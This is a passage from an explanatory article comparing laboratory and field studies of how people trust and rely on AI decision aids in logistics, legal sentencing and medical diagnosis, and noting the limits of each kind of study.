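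### Comparing the laboratory with the field

Laboratory and field studies of the same question sometimes produce different answers. Trust grew in the housing experiment when the system improved, but repeated improvements disrupted trust at the logistics company. Participants in the experiment saw one change, from useless to perfect suggestions, and had nothing to relearn. Planners who knew a system's quirks had to find out after every update which quirks still applied. Designers of the tumor program should probably tell doctors what an update changes, and researchers should retest the doctors' mental models afterward.

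The two kinds of study have more similar findings on errors. Trust recovered in the legal experiment, and the logistics experts trusted a system whose faults they knew well. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes both studies and another that followed people through four delivery-planning sessions over two weeks. Kahr concludes that familiarity makes people more tolerant of errors, and warns that the recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

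Field studies can also show what a laboratory measure misses. A planner who overrides a correct schedule to spare a tired driver would count as under-relying on the AI in most experiments. She may have made the better decision, because the system's criteria for a correct schedule didn't include the driver's fatigue. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations focused on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians.

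Field studies do not replace experiments. The hospitals using the sepsis tool had years of data from real patients, but they did not assign the tool at random. Although the legal experiments used random assignment, the sentences their participants chose were never carried out. Introducing a tool to hospital wards at different times can combine some of the strengths of both approaches, if the hospital is willing to delay it for some wards.

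Few researchers have done this kind of study. Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. According to Kahr's thesis, much of the research on trust measures it at a single moment. Jones and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that how people adjust to a chatbot's advice over repeated natural conversations "remains unknown." The longest controlled experiment described here lasted two weeks. The studies that cover years had no comparison group without explanations, so they can't show whether a doctor who still opens the tumor program's saliency maps after a year makes better diagnoses because of them.
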